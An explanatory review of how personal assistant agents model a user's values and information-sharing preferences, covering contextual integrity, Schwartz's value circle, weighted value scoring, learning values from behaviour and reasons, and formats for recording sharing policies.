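# How software agents represent a user's values and sharing preferences

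## Agents that act for a user, and what they must know about that user

In research on personal assistants, an agent is software that recommends or takes actions on behalf of one person, its user. Such agents sort mail, arrange meetings, book tables and set privacy options on phones. Much of this work involves sharing information about the user, such as a photo, a location or a phone number. An agent that does so needs some model of what its user thinks is right and what the user is willing to share, with whom and on what terms.

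In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe a restaurant that asks a booking agent for the user's phone number. Most people would find the request acceptable, but a user who has usually withheld personal data might refuse it. A group photo is harder, because the agent's user is only one of the people in it. In *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (2015), Alice and Bob negotiate over whether a third person may see a photo of the two of them. If Alice's agent posts the photo without consulting Bob, it acts for Alice but also affects Bob's privacy.

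### Values, norms, preferences and policies

A value is a broad goal or ideal, such as security, pleasure or benevolence, by which a person judges actions. The usual reference is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as motivational goals. An action promotes a value if it serves that value and demotes it if it works against it. Most contested actions promote some values and demote others, so an agent needs the user's value ordering, which is how the user ranks values by importance. The ordering can change with the situation. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) describes a visually impaired traveller who ranks safety above privacy on the road, so his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to friends. When a trusted friend travels with him, the agent has no reason to give up privacy in this way.

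A norm is a shared social expectation about what someone must, may or must not do in a context. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a framework for agents that weigh the values of everyone affected, uses two types of norm, commitments and prohibitions. In a commitment, one party owes it to another to bring about a result whenever a stated condition holds. For example, Frank, a student, owes it to his mother Grace to keep her informed of where he is whenever he is away from home. A prohibition has the same parts, but the first party must not bring about the result.

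A sharing preference is what a person wants disclosed or withheld, to whom and under what conditions. A sharing policy is the rule that actually determines who can see an item. *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* writes a policy as a pair, P = ⟨A, E⟩, where A is the set of groups with access and E is a set of individual exceptions. If A contains only "friends" and E contains only Charlie, who is a friend, then every friend except Charlie can see the item. If Charlie belongs to none of the groups in A, listing him in E gives him access.

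A user's values, preferences, norms and sharing policies can conflict. In an example from Ajmeri and colleagues, Frank has an agent that shares his location, and he is at a mathematics competition at Yale. Posting his location publicly keeps his commitment to his mother, Grace, and promotes pleasure and recognition, which he values, but reduces his security and privacy. Sharing only with friends also keeps the commitment, in their account, and trades some recognition for some safety. Both options satisfy the norm, so it cannot determine which to choose, and his values favor different options. Suppose Frank would rather tell nobody that evening. Acting on that preference would break his promise to his mother. If his app is still on a public setting from last month, the policy in force does not match his preference and may not match the value ordering he would endorse on reflection.

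*Ethics, Values, and Personal Agents*, an earlier poster by the same group (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues), treats norms as indicating whether an agent should do something and values as reasons for or against doing it. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) draws a similar distinction between context and person for language models. It labels a refusal "Base-Refusal" when the context of the task rules out the disclosure, and "Policy-Refusal" when the user's own policy does. The assistant should disclose only if the request passes both tests. The restaurant's request passes the first test but fails the second if the user is reserved. Oddly, a user's policy can only narrow what the context allows, so the scheme cannot accommodate someone who wants to be more open than is customary.

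### Recommending, deciding, and the people who are not the user

The same agent can recommend some actions, leaving the decision to the user, and take others itself. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, built a calendar agent and an email agent that compared each new situation with remembered ones, predicted what the user would do and computed a confidence level for the prediction. If the confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent offered a suggestion. If it was above a higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and kept a record that the user could inspect. Users set both thresholds separately for each type of action, so they could require more confidence where a mistake would be hard to undo.

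Disclosure is a clear candidate for a high threshold because an agent can move a misfiled email back but cannot take back a number it has given to a restaurant. Always asking the user has a drawback too. Flemings and colleagues point to "privacy fatigue", in which people who face constant requests for permission stop engaging with them. Their system, ARIEL, therefore allows the disclosure, denies it, or escalates the decision to the user when past decisions do not settle the case.

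An action may affect people other than the user, whether the user or the agent takes the last step. Ajmeri and colleagues assign every agent exactly one primary user and any number of other stakeholders. These may include the user's companions, since sharing the location of a user named Frank also reveals who is with him. When Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square, Harold forbids him to share Harold's location publicly, so the agent tells only Grace. Murukannaiah and colleagues add that some affected people have no part in the decision. When a patient is transferred between care teams, the nurse and the physician can act within the system, but the patient generally cannot.

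*PACCART* (2023) calls the people to whom a group photo or a jointly edited document pertains its co-owners, and a clash between their wishes a multiuser privacy conflict. Even a disclosure with a single sender can look different to the sender, the person whom the information concerns and the recipient. *CIDER* (2026), a dataset of disclosure preferences, has separate versions of its questions for each of these roles, including versions in which the sender's AI assistant does the sharing.

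### Contextual integrity

Most of this research describes disclosures using terms from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context, such as health care, education or friendship. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) contrasts this with the view of privacy as secrecy. Under the theory, a client who learns a lawyer's credentials, or a tax office that learns a citizen's earnings, does not reduce anyone's privacy, because those in such roles are supposed to have that information.

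Comparing a flow with a norm requires specifying five parameters. Flemings and colleagues use these parameters to record every request to an agent. The parameters of the restaurant's request are as follows.

| Parameter | The restaurant's request |
|---|---|
| Data type | phone number |
| Data subject (whom the data is about) | the user |
| Sender | the user's agent |
| Recipient | the restaurant |
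| Transmission principle | to complete a table reservation |

A change in any row can change whether sharing is appropriate. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes a refund scenario in which a billing office needs someone's bank details, but a fellow student asks for them. The bank details and the stated need are appropriate for a refund, but the student is the wrong recipient.

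An agent may find it hard to determine the recipient's role. *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (Kola, Jonker and colleagues, 2022) compares dinner with a friend to dinner with a prospective employer. The user will behave differently at each, but the surroundings may be much the same, and sensors alone are a poor guide to which dinner it is. So the agent has to get facts about relationships from the user. Kola and colleagues suggest collecting stable facts at the start and asking about the rest only when something is missing.

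The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five parameters. Nissenbaum uses the term for a constraint on the flow of information, such as that it happens with the subject's consent, in confidence, as the law requires, or in exchange for money. Consent is therefore only one possible principle, and someone other than the subject can give it, as when a parent consents for a child. Her example is a video camera in a public place. Passers-by can see each other, but people on camera cannot see who is watching them. This difference remains even if, as the camera's defenders may argue, any passer-by could see the same people.

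Flemings and colleagues define the principle more loosely, as a purpose, a condition or both. The difference matters for an agent because a user who gives a number "to complete the booking" has not settled whether the restaurant may later use it for advertising. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

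Norms can be bad, and the theory includes three criteria for judging them: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality protects patients from embarrassment and discrimination. It also serves the purpose of health care, because patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away. But that purpose can also be a reason to share a patient's data against their wishes, when health officials need it to contain a disease. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default because she sees them as a settled compromise between many interests. She concedes that critics may see them as serving only the powerful.

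Builders of personal agents often keep the five parameters but change the standard of judgement. Flemings and colleagues ask whether the user's earlier decisions imply approval of the new request, because general norms cannot identify a person who declines what most people accept. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that control by the data subject is the only test of privacy. Relying on the user's earlier decisions seems harmless for the user's own phone number. It would be much less so for a friend's diagnosis, because a talkative user's past approvals are no evidence that the diagnosis should be shared. Flemings and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the data subject in their formal model as always the user. Their model therefore does not fit the group photo, which has several subjects.

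### Why sharing became the main test case

People make sharing decisions constantly. Liu, Andersen and colleagues estimate in *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions* that an average phone user has 50 or more apps, many of which request two or three permissions, so one person may have to configure 100 settings or more. They also find no good default settings, because preferences differ too much from person to person. Photos and locations often involve someone else as well. Sharing therefore presents most of the difficulties of acting for another person, but the stakes are low enough for researchers to study it.

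Location sharing is also convenient for researchers to study. Ajmeri and colleagues chose it partly to show that ethical decisions arise in daily life and not only in trolley problems (thought experiments about whom a runaway tram should hit), and partly because they could get realistic preferences from people in a survey. Their respondents chose whether to share with everyone, friends, companions or no one. Researchers can compare an agent's choice with a person's on such a scale far more easily than they can for most moral questions.

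The hardest part of the problem is that users may be unable to tell the agent what they want. Flemings and colleagues doubt that people can write out their access rules in advance. Murukannaiah and colleagues go further and think that asking people which values they prefer is probably futile, citing evidence that answers to hypothetical moral questions fail to predict real behaviour. That evidence concerns trolley-style dilemmas, so applying it to holiday photos is a guess, though a reasonable one. They want agents to learn from what users do, whether users approve of the agent's actions, and how other people react. Their doubts about asking people are also somewhat at odds with *Elessar*, which shares three of its four authors with their paper, appeared at the same conference and rests on survey answers from 58 students. Asking someone which audience they would choose at an airport with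 friends is still hypothetical, but it is probably closer to a real decision than asking whether they prefer security to privacy.

### From interface agents to language-model agents

The idea of delegating computer tasks to an agent goes back to Nicholas Negroponte and Alan Kay, and many working "interface agents" appeared in the 1990s. Maes and Kozierok wanted theirs to learn by watching the user, because writing rules took users too much effort, and hand-built expert knowledge took a lot of work to build and could not adapt. Results across the field were uneven. Middleton's survey, *Interface agents*, reports that users of one system, Open Sesame!, followed 2 of its 129 suggestions. Later, privacy assistants took on a narrower job. *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) presented one that asked a few questions, matched the user to a profile of like-minded people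 and recommended app permissions. *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), a Carnegie Mellon news report on the field study, says that the 49 people who used the assistant accepted almost 80% of its recommendations. People accept many defaults without much thought, so it is more telling that participants changed only 5% of the recommended settings after receiving daily messages about surprising behaviour by their apps. However, the profiles captured only the phone owner's willingness to share, although a phone's contact list consists of other people's details.

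Around 2020, value-aware agents began to model people other than the user. Murukannaiah and colleagues argued that ethics concerns relations between several parties and that research on single agents had left most of this out. *Elessar* turned this argument into a decision procedure, and ELVIRA, another agent of the period, combined values with personal benefit when recommending how to share a photo. Language-model agents, which use a large language model with access to data and tools to make decisions, have since widened the range of tasks. *PrivAct* (2026) gives email management and message drafting as typical tasks, and notes that they require access to material such as private notes and chats. Flemings and colleagues attribute the appeal of language models to in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt without retraining. They say that older assistants needed either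 new rules for each domain or data from many users, while a language model can generalise from a few of one user's decisions. The information these agents work from is often quite informal. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), the prompt contains the user's name and instruction, descriptions of the tools, memories from earlier sessions and the steps already completed, and the model must then produce the outgoing message or other action. A privacy-enhanced version adds one rule telling the agent to consider whether the sender and recipient are appropriate before it discloses anything.

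## How a user's values are represented and learned

Before an agent can weigh a user's values, its designers must decide which values it will consider and how it will store their relative importance. The agent then needs evidence about its user, which it can get from a questionnaire, the user's actions or the reasons the user gives.

### Schwartz's ten values, and lists made for one context

Most designers start from Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges ten values in a circle. People in many cultures share these values but rank them differently. The table follows the order of the circle, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first.

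| Value | Aim | Higher-order direction |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | novelty and excitement | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure | between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by the standards of one's society | self-enhancement |
| Power | status and control over people or resources | self-enhancement |
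| Security | safety and stability | conservation |
| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking expectations | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of a culture or religion | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values on the circle have related aims, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Posting a video of a reckless stunt, for instance, can promote both stimulation and hedonism, but it will probably demote security or conformity. An agent can also use the circle as a weak check on its model of a user. A person could rank both power and universalism at the top, but this is unusual enough that the agent might ask again.

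Schwartz's evidence for the circle came from surveys that showed which priorities tend to go together in the same people. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, looked for the circle in private chat messages. They had a language model rate conversations for each of the ten values. Ratings for neighbouring values had a weak positive correlation (0.26 on average), and ratings for opposite values had a weak negative one (−0.17). They also named Schwartz's theory in the model's instructions, so part of the pattern may come from descriptions of it in the model's training data.

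Privacy is not one of the ten values, which is a problem for an agent that shares photos. A designer could treat it as part of self-direction, as control over one's own life, or as part of security, but these lie in different parts of the circle and conflict with different values. The designer could instead build a list of values for one context. In Axies, a method that Enrico Liscio and colleagues published in 2021, human annotators read people's written opinions on a topic and name the values in them, while language-processing software picks which opinion they see next.

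*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) describes a list of this type that four annotators made by hand. They read residents' comments from a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân and agreed on 18 values. The five most frequent were cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. "Leadership" means that a person or organisation should take charge of making the energy system sustainable. That value is relevant to energy policy but not to sharing holiday photos, so a new context needs a new list. Schwartz's values are vaguer about any single decision, but an agent can reuse them in every context, and they come with a tested questionnaire.

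### Orderings, weights and comparisons in context

The simplest record of a user's priorities is a total ordering, a ranking in which any two values can be compared. Liscio and colleagues allow ties, so a user may care equally about security and privacy. They accept that some people would call two values incomparable, but their definition does not allow it.

An ordering does not settle what to do when an action promotes one value and demotes another. One remedy is to turn ranks into weights and add them up, as the photo-sharing agent ELVIRA does. With n values, the score of an action a is

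V(a) = Σ (n + 1 − i) × pᵢ(a), summed over i = 1 to n,

where pᵢ(a) is +1 if the action promotes the user's i-th most important value, −1 if it demotes that value and 0 if it leaves the value untouched. Four values therefore have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and scores run from −10 to +10.

Suppose a user at a concert ranks pleasure first, then security, recognition and privacy. The agent can share the user's location with everyone, friends or no one.

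| Audience | Pleasure (4) | Security (3) | Recognition (2) | Privacy (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 4 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 2 |
| Friends | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| No one | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −4 + 3 − 2 + 1 = −2 |

The agent recommends telling friends. If pleasure and privacy swap places in the ranking, the scores become −4, −3 and 4, and the agent recommends telling no one.

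The sum ignores how much more a user cares about one value than the next, so someone who cares about security above all else has the same weights as someone who slightly prefers it to pleasure. An action that demotes the top value and promotes the other three scores −4 + 6 = 2, so the agent would prefer it to doing nothing, even for a user who regards the top value as non-negotiable. The sum also ignores how strongly an action promotes or demotes a value. A mildly unflattering photo and one that could lead to the user losing a job may both score −1 on security.

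Numerical weights can preserve both kinds of information, provided the agent also measures how far each action serves each value. Elessar gives values numerical weights too. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A short route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, because of congestion. A motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are

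- city centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
- motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver takes the motorway because its large advantage in sustainability outweighs its small disadvantage in efficiency, even though efficiency matters more to them. An agent that had only the driver's ranking of the two values, and a plus or minus sign for each route on each value, would have picked the city centre.

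Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that weights mean nothing without the units of measurement. If a change of unit made the driver's time figures ten times larger, the city route would score better under the same weights, at −38 against −43.2. A weighted sum also implies that enough of one value can always compensate for the loss of another, which many people would reject when a child's safety is at stake.

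An agent can instead store pairwise preferences tied to a context, such as "when travelling alone, safety over privacy". This suits users whose priorities change with context, and they don't have to answer questions about situations they have never faced. But Schwartz's ten values form 45 pairs, and each new context could need its own set of comparisons. The comparisons do not record how strong a preference is. They may also be circular, with security above pleasure, pleasure above recognition and recognition above security, in which case no ranking fits them. In an unfamiliar context, the agent cannot use the stored preferences unless it can judge which known context is most similar.

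### Asking with a questionnaire

The most direct way to get an ordering of a user's values is Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Its 21-item version is short enough to complete when signing up. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, for instance someone who thinks it important to live in secure surroundings, and the user rates how much this person is like them on a six-point scale. Universalism has three items and every other value has two. The score for a value is the average of the ratings for its items.

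Researchers then usually subtract the user's average over all 21 items, because some people rate everything highly. This matters when comparing people but doesn't change any one user's ranking, so an agent with a single user can skip it. Ties are a bigger problem. Averaging two answers on a six-point scale gives only 11 possible scores, so several of the ten values will often have the same score, and the agent needs other evidence to rank them.

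Koo and colleagues describe priorities measured this way as relatively stable over time, so an agent could ask about them once and rarely again. Liscio and colleagues note the criticism that value questionnaires are incomplete and insensitive to context. Murukannaiah and colleagues' doubts about asking people for their value preferences also apply here, perhaps more strongly, because the portraits are more abstract than a decision about a photo.

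### Learning from what the user does

Learning from behaviour avoids these questions but makes the agent's task harder. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) tested how much harder in the ultimatum game, where a proposer demands part of a sum of money and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything.

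The proposers were simulated. Each had one number for how much it valued wealth over fairness and another, w, for how much weight it gave its own values as opposed to the prevailing norm. It calculated its demand as

demand = w × (demand its values favour) + (1 − w) × (demand the norm suggests).

Each simulated proposer estimated the norm as the midpoint between the lowest demand it had seen refused and the highest it had seen accepted. The researchers tuned the population to a dataset of 5,950 human demands and replies. In the first round, people demanded 562 out of 1,000 on average and the simulated proposers demanded 558. By the tenth round the gap had widened, with people demanding 584 and the simulated proposers 647.

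A second program then tried all 19,392 combinations of the two numbers to see which fitted each proposer's demands. With fewer than four rounds of data, an average of 69 combinations fitted equally well. More rounds helped, but still only about 60% of the proposers had a single best explanation. This is discouraging because the case was easy. It involved just two values and one norm, and the program had the exact formula by which the proposers decided, which an agent observing a person would not have.

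The researchers tried two ways of reducing the ambiguity. In one, the program took over as responder and accepted or refused further demands to expose the proposer to new situations. In the other, it asked "what if" questions, such as what the proposer would have demanded next if an accepted offer had been refused. Starting from ten observed rounds, the share of proposers with a unique explanation rose from 57% to 87% with further play and to 84% with "what if" questions. Further play took an average of 8.2 extra interactions, and the questions took 1.8. The questions therefore seem better suited to an agent that needs to limit privacy fatigue. However, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that a person may struggle to remember an earlier round and imagine it going differently, while a simulated proposer does this perfectly.

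Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues study longer sequences of actions. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the goals that would explain it. Their method has two stages. It starts by learning what each value means in practice, from pairs of action sequences τ and τ′ labelled with how much better one serves the value:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)),

where A(τ) is the degree to which a sequence serves the value. Two equally good sequences give y = 0.5, and a lead of one unit gives about 0.73. The size of the lead matters because, as in the driver's case, a large gain on a minor value can outweigh a small loss on a major one. The method then adjusts the user's weights until an agent acting on them would take the same actions in the same situations, equally often.

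In a simulation of firefighters who balanced professionalism against saving lives whatever the consequences, the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. The learned model also predicted over 99% of the firefighters' preferences between randomly chosen pairs of action sequences. But the conditions were ideal, because the simulated firefighters followed their weights consistently and the program had their full decision rules, whereas a real agent would have only a sample of behaviour. The first stage also used 10,000 labelled pairs for each value, more than any user would supply. One set of labels could serve a whole population, since the method assumes that everyone agrees on what the values mean, but that assumption is more plausible for fuel consumption than for privacy.

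Grouping similar users also reduces the input an agent needs from each one. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) had simulated users compare pairs of action sequences, both overall and on each value, and learned a shared set of value weights for each group. In a test with 15 simulated firefighters who had five different sets of weights between them, the method usually found four groups, and the group weights reproduced about 97% of the individuals' preferences. Liu and colleagues' phone privacy assistant used its profiles in a similar way. Real users may not fall into groups as neatly as the simulated ones did.

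### Why choices leave values open, and what reasons add

In the concert example, the ambiguity arises because different rankings of values can predict the same choice. Suppose the agent sees the user share with friends and tries to infer their ranking. The original ranking (pleasure, security, recognition, privacy) predicts this choice, with scores of 2 for everyone, 3 for friends and −2 for no one. If security moves above pleasure, the scores become 0, 2 and 0, so the user still chooses friends. However, an action that promotes pleasure, demotes security and affects nothing else would score +1 under the original ranking and −1 under the second, so users with these rankings would choose differently.

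Four values can be ordered in 24 ways, and five of those orders predict sharing with friends. All five put security above recognition and pleasure above privacy, so the agent has learned those two preferences. But it can't tell how highly the user ranks pleasure, which is first in three of the orders, second in one and third in another. These inferences also assume that the agent has correctly judged which values each audience promotes.

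More observations help only if they include choices where the user's values conflict. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers choosing routes on part of Shanghai's road network, weighing sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes exactly but were sometimes quite wrong. For one driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It gave weight to sustainability, which the driver didn't care about, because faster roads also tend to save fuel. Privacy and security probably overlap similarly in sharing decisions, since a smaller audience usually serves both. An agent that confuses them will make good decisions until they conflict, as when a worried parent asks where the user is.

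People's mistakes make it even harder to infer their values from their behaviour. A 2018 result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong, cited by both Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues and Liscio and colleagues, implies that behaviour alone is not enough to determine both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. Someone who posts their location publicly every day may love recognition or may never have found the setting that makes it private. The agent therefore has to assume something about how people decide before it can infer their values from their actions.

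A user's reasons for a choice give the agent a different kind of evidence. If the concert-goer says they were afraid of being followed home, and the agent takes this to mean that security matters most, only two of the five orderings remain. Liscio and colleagues built a method on this idea, drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deliberating. A person's explanation of a considered choice should therefore show the values behind it.

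The data came from the energy consultation, in which 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policy options. Of these, 876 gave a total of 3,229 written reasons. The choice-only method starts with a table of which values are relevant to which options. It then scores each value by adding up the points a resident gave to the relevant options. A resident who gave the options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points would score 100 on cost-effectiveness, 80 on cooperation, 70 on nature, 60 on leadership and 30 on self-determination.

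The combined method corrects the table for each resident. For example, the table may link an option to cost-effectiveness, while a resident who chose that option wrote only about cooperation. If cost-effectiveness ranks above cooperation for that resident, the method removes the link between cost-effectiveness and the option, then recalculates the ranking. It makes similar corrections when a resident's reasons for different options conflict, and uses mentions of a value to break any remaining ties.

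Two evaluators who knew the consultation read residents' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the choice-only method. Ranking values only by how often a resident mentioned them did almost as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from the reasons themselves. The choice-only method was also a weak baseline, because the starting table linked cost-effectiveness to all six options, so that value ranked first or tied for first whatever a resident chose.

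A bigger worry is whether the standard of comparison is reliable. The two evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the residents themselves. If two people cannot agree on what someone values after seeing both the choices and the explanation, an agent's confident ranking deserves some suspicion. People can also invent reasons after the fact. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices come more from intuition than from reasoning, and respond that they are interested in deliberation. This is fair for public policy, but most people do not deliberate much before sharing a photo.

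Asking users for reasons takes up their time, so it would help to know whom to ask, or about what. Liscio and colleagues tried starting with the residents whose choices implied a ranking of values most different from the one implied by their written reasons. They simulated this by revealing the annotators' labels for those residents' comments and retraining a language model that identified values in text. This method worked no better than picking residents at random. It often put residents who had written little first, because a few comments produce a ranking full of ties, which differs greatly from the ranking based on choices.

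### Inferring values from other values

Even an agent that interpreted a user's past behaviour perfectly would learn what they value only in situations they had been in. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem and proposes to solve it by inferring values from other values. He uses "value" for anything a person wants, which is broader than Schwartz's sense and includes what this reference calls preferences. His example is that he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had the chance to show this, but anyone could guess it from his interest in staying healthy.

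The argument is that people want many things because those things lead to others. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. An agent that knows she wants to avoid flu, and believes vaccination helps, can infer that she wants the vaccination. It can also reason in the other direction, from seeing her vaccinated to her wish to avoid flu. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus its effects on everything else the person cares about:

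V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

The impact of o on x is the expected value of x if o happens minus its expected value if o does not, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected value is −20 without vaccination and −5 with it, so the impact of vaccination is 15. If she believed she was immune, the impact would be 0.

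De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have missed this because they represent what people want with utility functions, which record how much someone values each outcome but not why. The numerical weights described earlier also omit the reasons. This omission could matter a great deal for a sharing agent. A user who hides their address because a former partner is stalking them would presumably also object to sharing a photo that shows their street sign, even if they have never had to decide about one. An agent that has recorded only "address: do not share" would miss the connection.

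An agent must first find the right reason for a person's choice, which can be difficult. Someone might hide an address only to avoid junk mail and not mind the street sign. De Font-Reaulx illustrates this ambiguity with Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Prior knowledge that Ben hates anchovies would make the second explanation more likely. De Font-Reaulx suggests combining such knowledge with the observed choice in a probabilistic model of the person's beliefs and wants. He presents an argument and a formula but does not test the approach on people, so it is unclear how often an agent would have enough prior knowledge to pick the right explanation.

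### Whether values stay the same across relationships

The case for asking users about their values once, at sign-up, depends on those values being stable. Kola and colleagues cite Schwartz for the claim that value preferences are consistent across situations. Their agent predicts which values a social situation promotes or demotes and compares this with what the user cares about. The user's priorities stay the same even when the situation changes the effects of an action.

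This offers another explanation for the behaviour of the visually impaired traveller from the previous section, whose agent takes no photographs when a friend is with him. His ordering of values may change when the friend is there, or he may always rank safety above privacy, but the photographs don't make him safer when he has company. His behaviour fits both explanations. The second needs only one stored ordering, but it requires the agent to understand the situation better.

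*Value Faces* seems at first to offer evidence against stable values. Koo and colleagues collected 79 chat histories from 18 people and split them into conversations at two-hour gaps. They had a language model rate each conversation from 1 to 5 on each of Schwartz's ten values, or answer that there was no evidence. They combined the ratings into a profile for each relationship, giving more weight to revealing conversations.

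The profiles differed between relationships. A simple classifier given only the value ratings for an unseen conversation matched it to the right relationship 36.8% of the time, against 23.0% by chance. Before seeing any results, participants also said whether they showed more of a given value towards one contact than another. When they picked one contact, their choice agreed with the software's 71% of the time. The questions covered the largest differences the software had found for each person, so agreement on smaller differences could well be lower. Most participants were students or recent students, and the median age was 19.5.

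However, Koo and colleagues treat the profiles as measures of what a person expresses to a particular contact, not as estimates of underlying values, since someone can hold a value without expressing it. One participant said that achievement mattered far more to him than it appeared to in his chats. Another expressed power more and benevolence less in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member, and he attributed the difference to what each role required. These findings are consistent with Schwartz's view that a person has fairly stable general priorities and that situations make some of them more prominent.

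An agent that learns only from a user's work chat may infer an ordering of values that the user's family would not recognise, and then apply it to family photos. The value labels can also mislead. One participant found that "security" referred to her cautious wording in one work relationship and to her concerns about data privacy in another. The model took another participant's joke with his mother literally and rated him low on universalism. Some of the variation also reflects what people use text for, since several participants saved important conversations for calls or meetings.

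### Whether values predict sharing choices

A user's values are of little use to a sharing agent unless they help predict what the user would share. The most direct test of this concerns conflicts between agreements about sharing location. For example, a user might promise to tell their family where they are whenever they go out, and later promise friends to keep a meeting place secret. When the user meets those friends there, the agent cannot keep both promises. In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) propose that the agent should keep the promise that better supports the user's values, such as privacy and safety.

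They tested this in a study with 396 people. Participants supplied value profiles, created location-sharing agreements in simulated tasks and stated how they would want conflicts between those agreements resolved, according to the dataset's description, *Automatic conflict resolution of social commitments using value-based models* (Kayal, 2017). Knowing a participant's values significantly improved predictions of their preferred resolution, as did knowing which agreement was more recent and what type of norm each one involved. Kayal's thesis, *Normative Social Applications*, which preceded the article, reports that models using both value profiles and these features of the agreements could resolve the vast majority of conflicts.

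This is some evidence that asking people about their values can be useful, because the profiles helped predict decisions that people made separately. It does not show that values are enough by themselves, since the successful models also used recency and norm type, which an agent can read from the agreements without knowing the user's values. The participants also stated their preferences in simulated tasks, and people may choose differently when their own family is waiting to hear where they are.

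## How sharing preferences are recorded and predicted

An agent can also skip values and represent sharing preferences directly, meaning what its user wants disclosed, to whom and on what conditions. It then needs a format for recording these preferences and a way to predict the ones its user hasn't stated, because nobody will state a preference for every photo and every possible recipient.

### One preference in four formats

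Suppose Nadia is willing to share her beach photos with her close friends but not with her colleagues. An agent could record this preference in at least four ways.

| Format | Nadia's preference |
|---|---|
| Network distance with a minimum closeness | ⟨1, 3⟩: people directly connected to her, with a closeness of at least 3 on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| Named group | everyone on her "close friends" list, with no exceptions |
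| Contextual-integrity flow | a beach photo, of Nadia, from her agent, to a close friend, to share holiday news: appropriate |
| Norm | permitted: showing beach photos to close friends; prohibited: showing them to colleagues |

In the first format, the distance is the number of links on the shortest path between Nadia and the viewer, and every link on that path must reach the minimum closeness. Changing the pair to ⟨2, 3⟩ would add the close friends of her close friends, some of whom she may never have met. Software can estimate closeness, so Nadia doesn't have to sort her contacts. But the format doesn't record the kind of relationship, so a colleague she is close to would see the beach photos.

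A named group keeps that colleague out, and Nadia can add exceptions for individuals. But the group doesn't record degrees of closeness, and someone has to keep the list up to date. *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media* (2014) combines the two formats, with a minimum closeness for each type of relationship plus named exceptions. Nadia could require a closeness of 3 from friends and 5 from colleagues. The paper also measures how far apart two such policies are, and warns against averaging the differences, because a large disagreement about friends would almost disappear in the average if the policies agreed about family and colleagues.

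Unlike these two formats, a contextual-integrity flow has a transmission principle, which covers why someone receives a photo and what they may do with it. Nadia could approve of sending a photo to a friend who is planning the same trip, but object to a travel company using it in an advert. The drawback is the number of possible flows. One survey about smart speakers needed 825 questions to cover 15 types of data in eight scenarios. An agent that stores flows therefore has to generalise from a few examples. ARIEL, from Flemings and colleagues, generalises from its user's past decisions.

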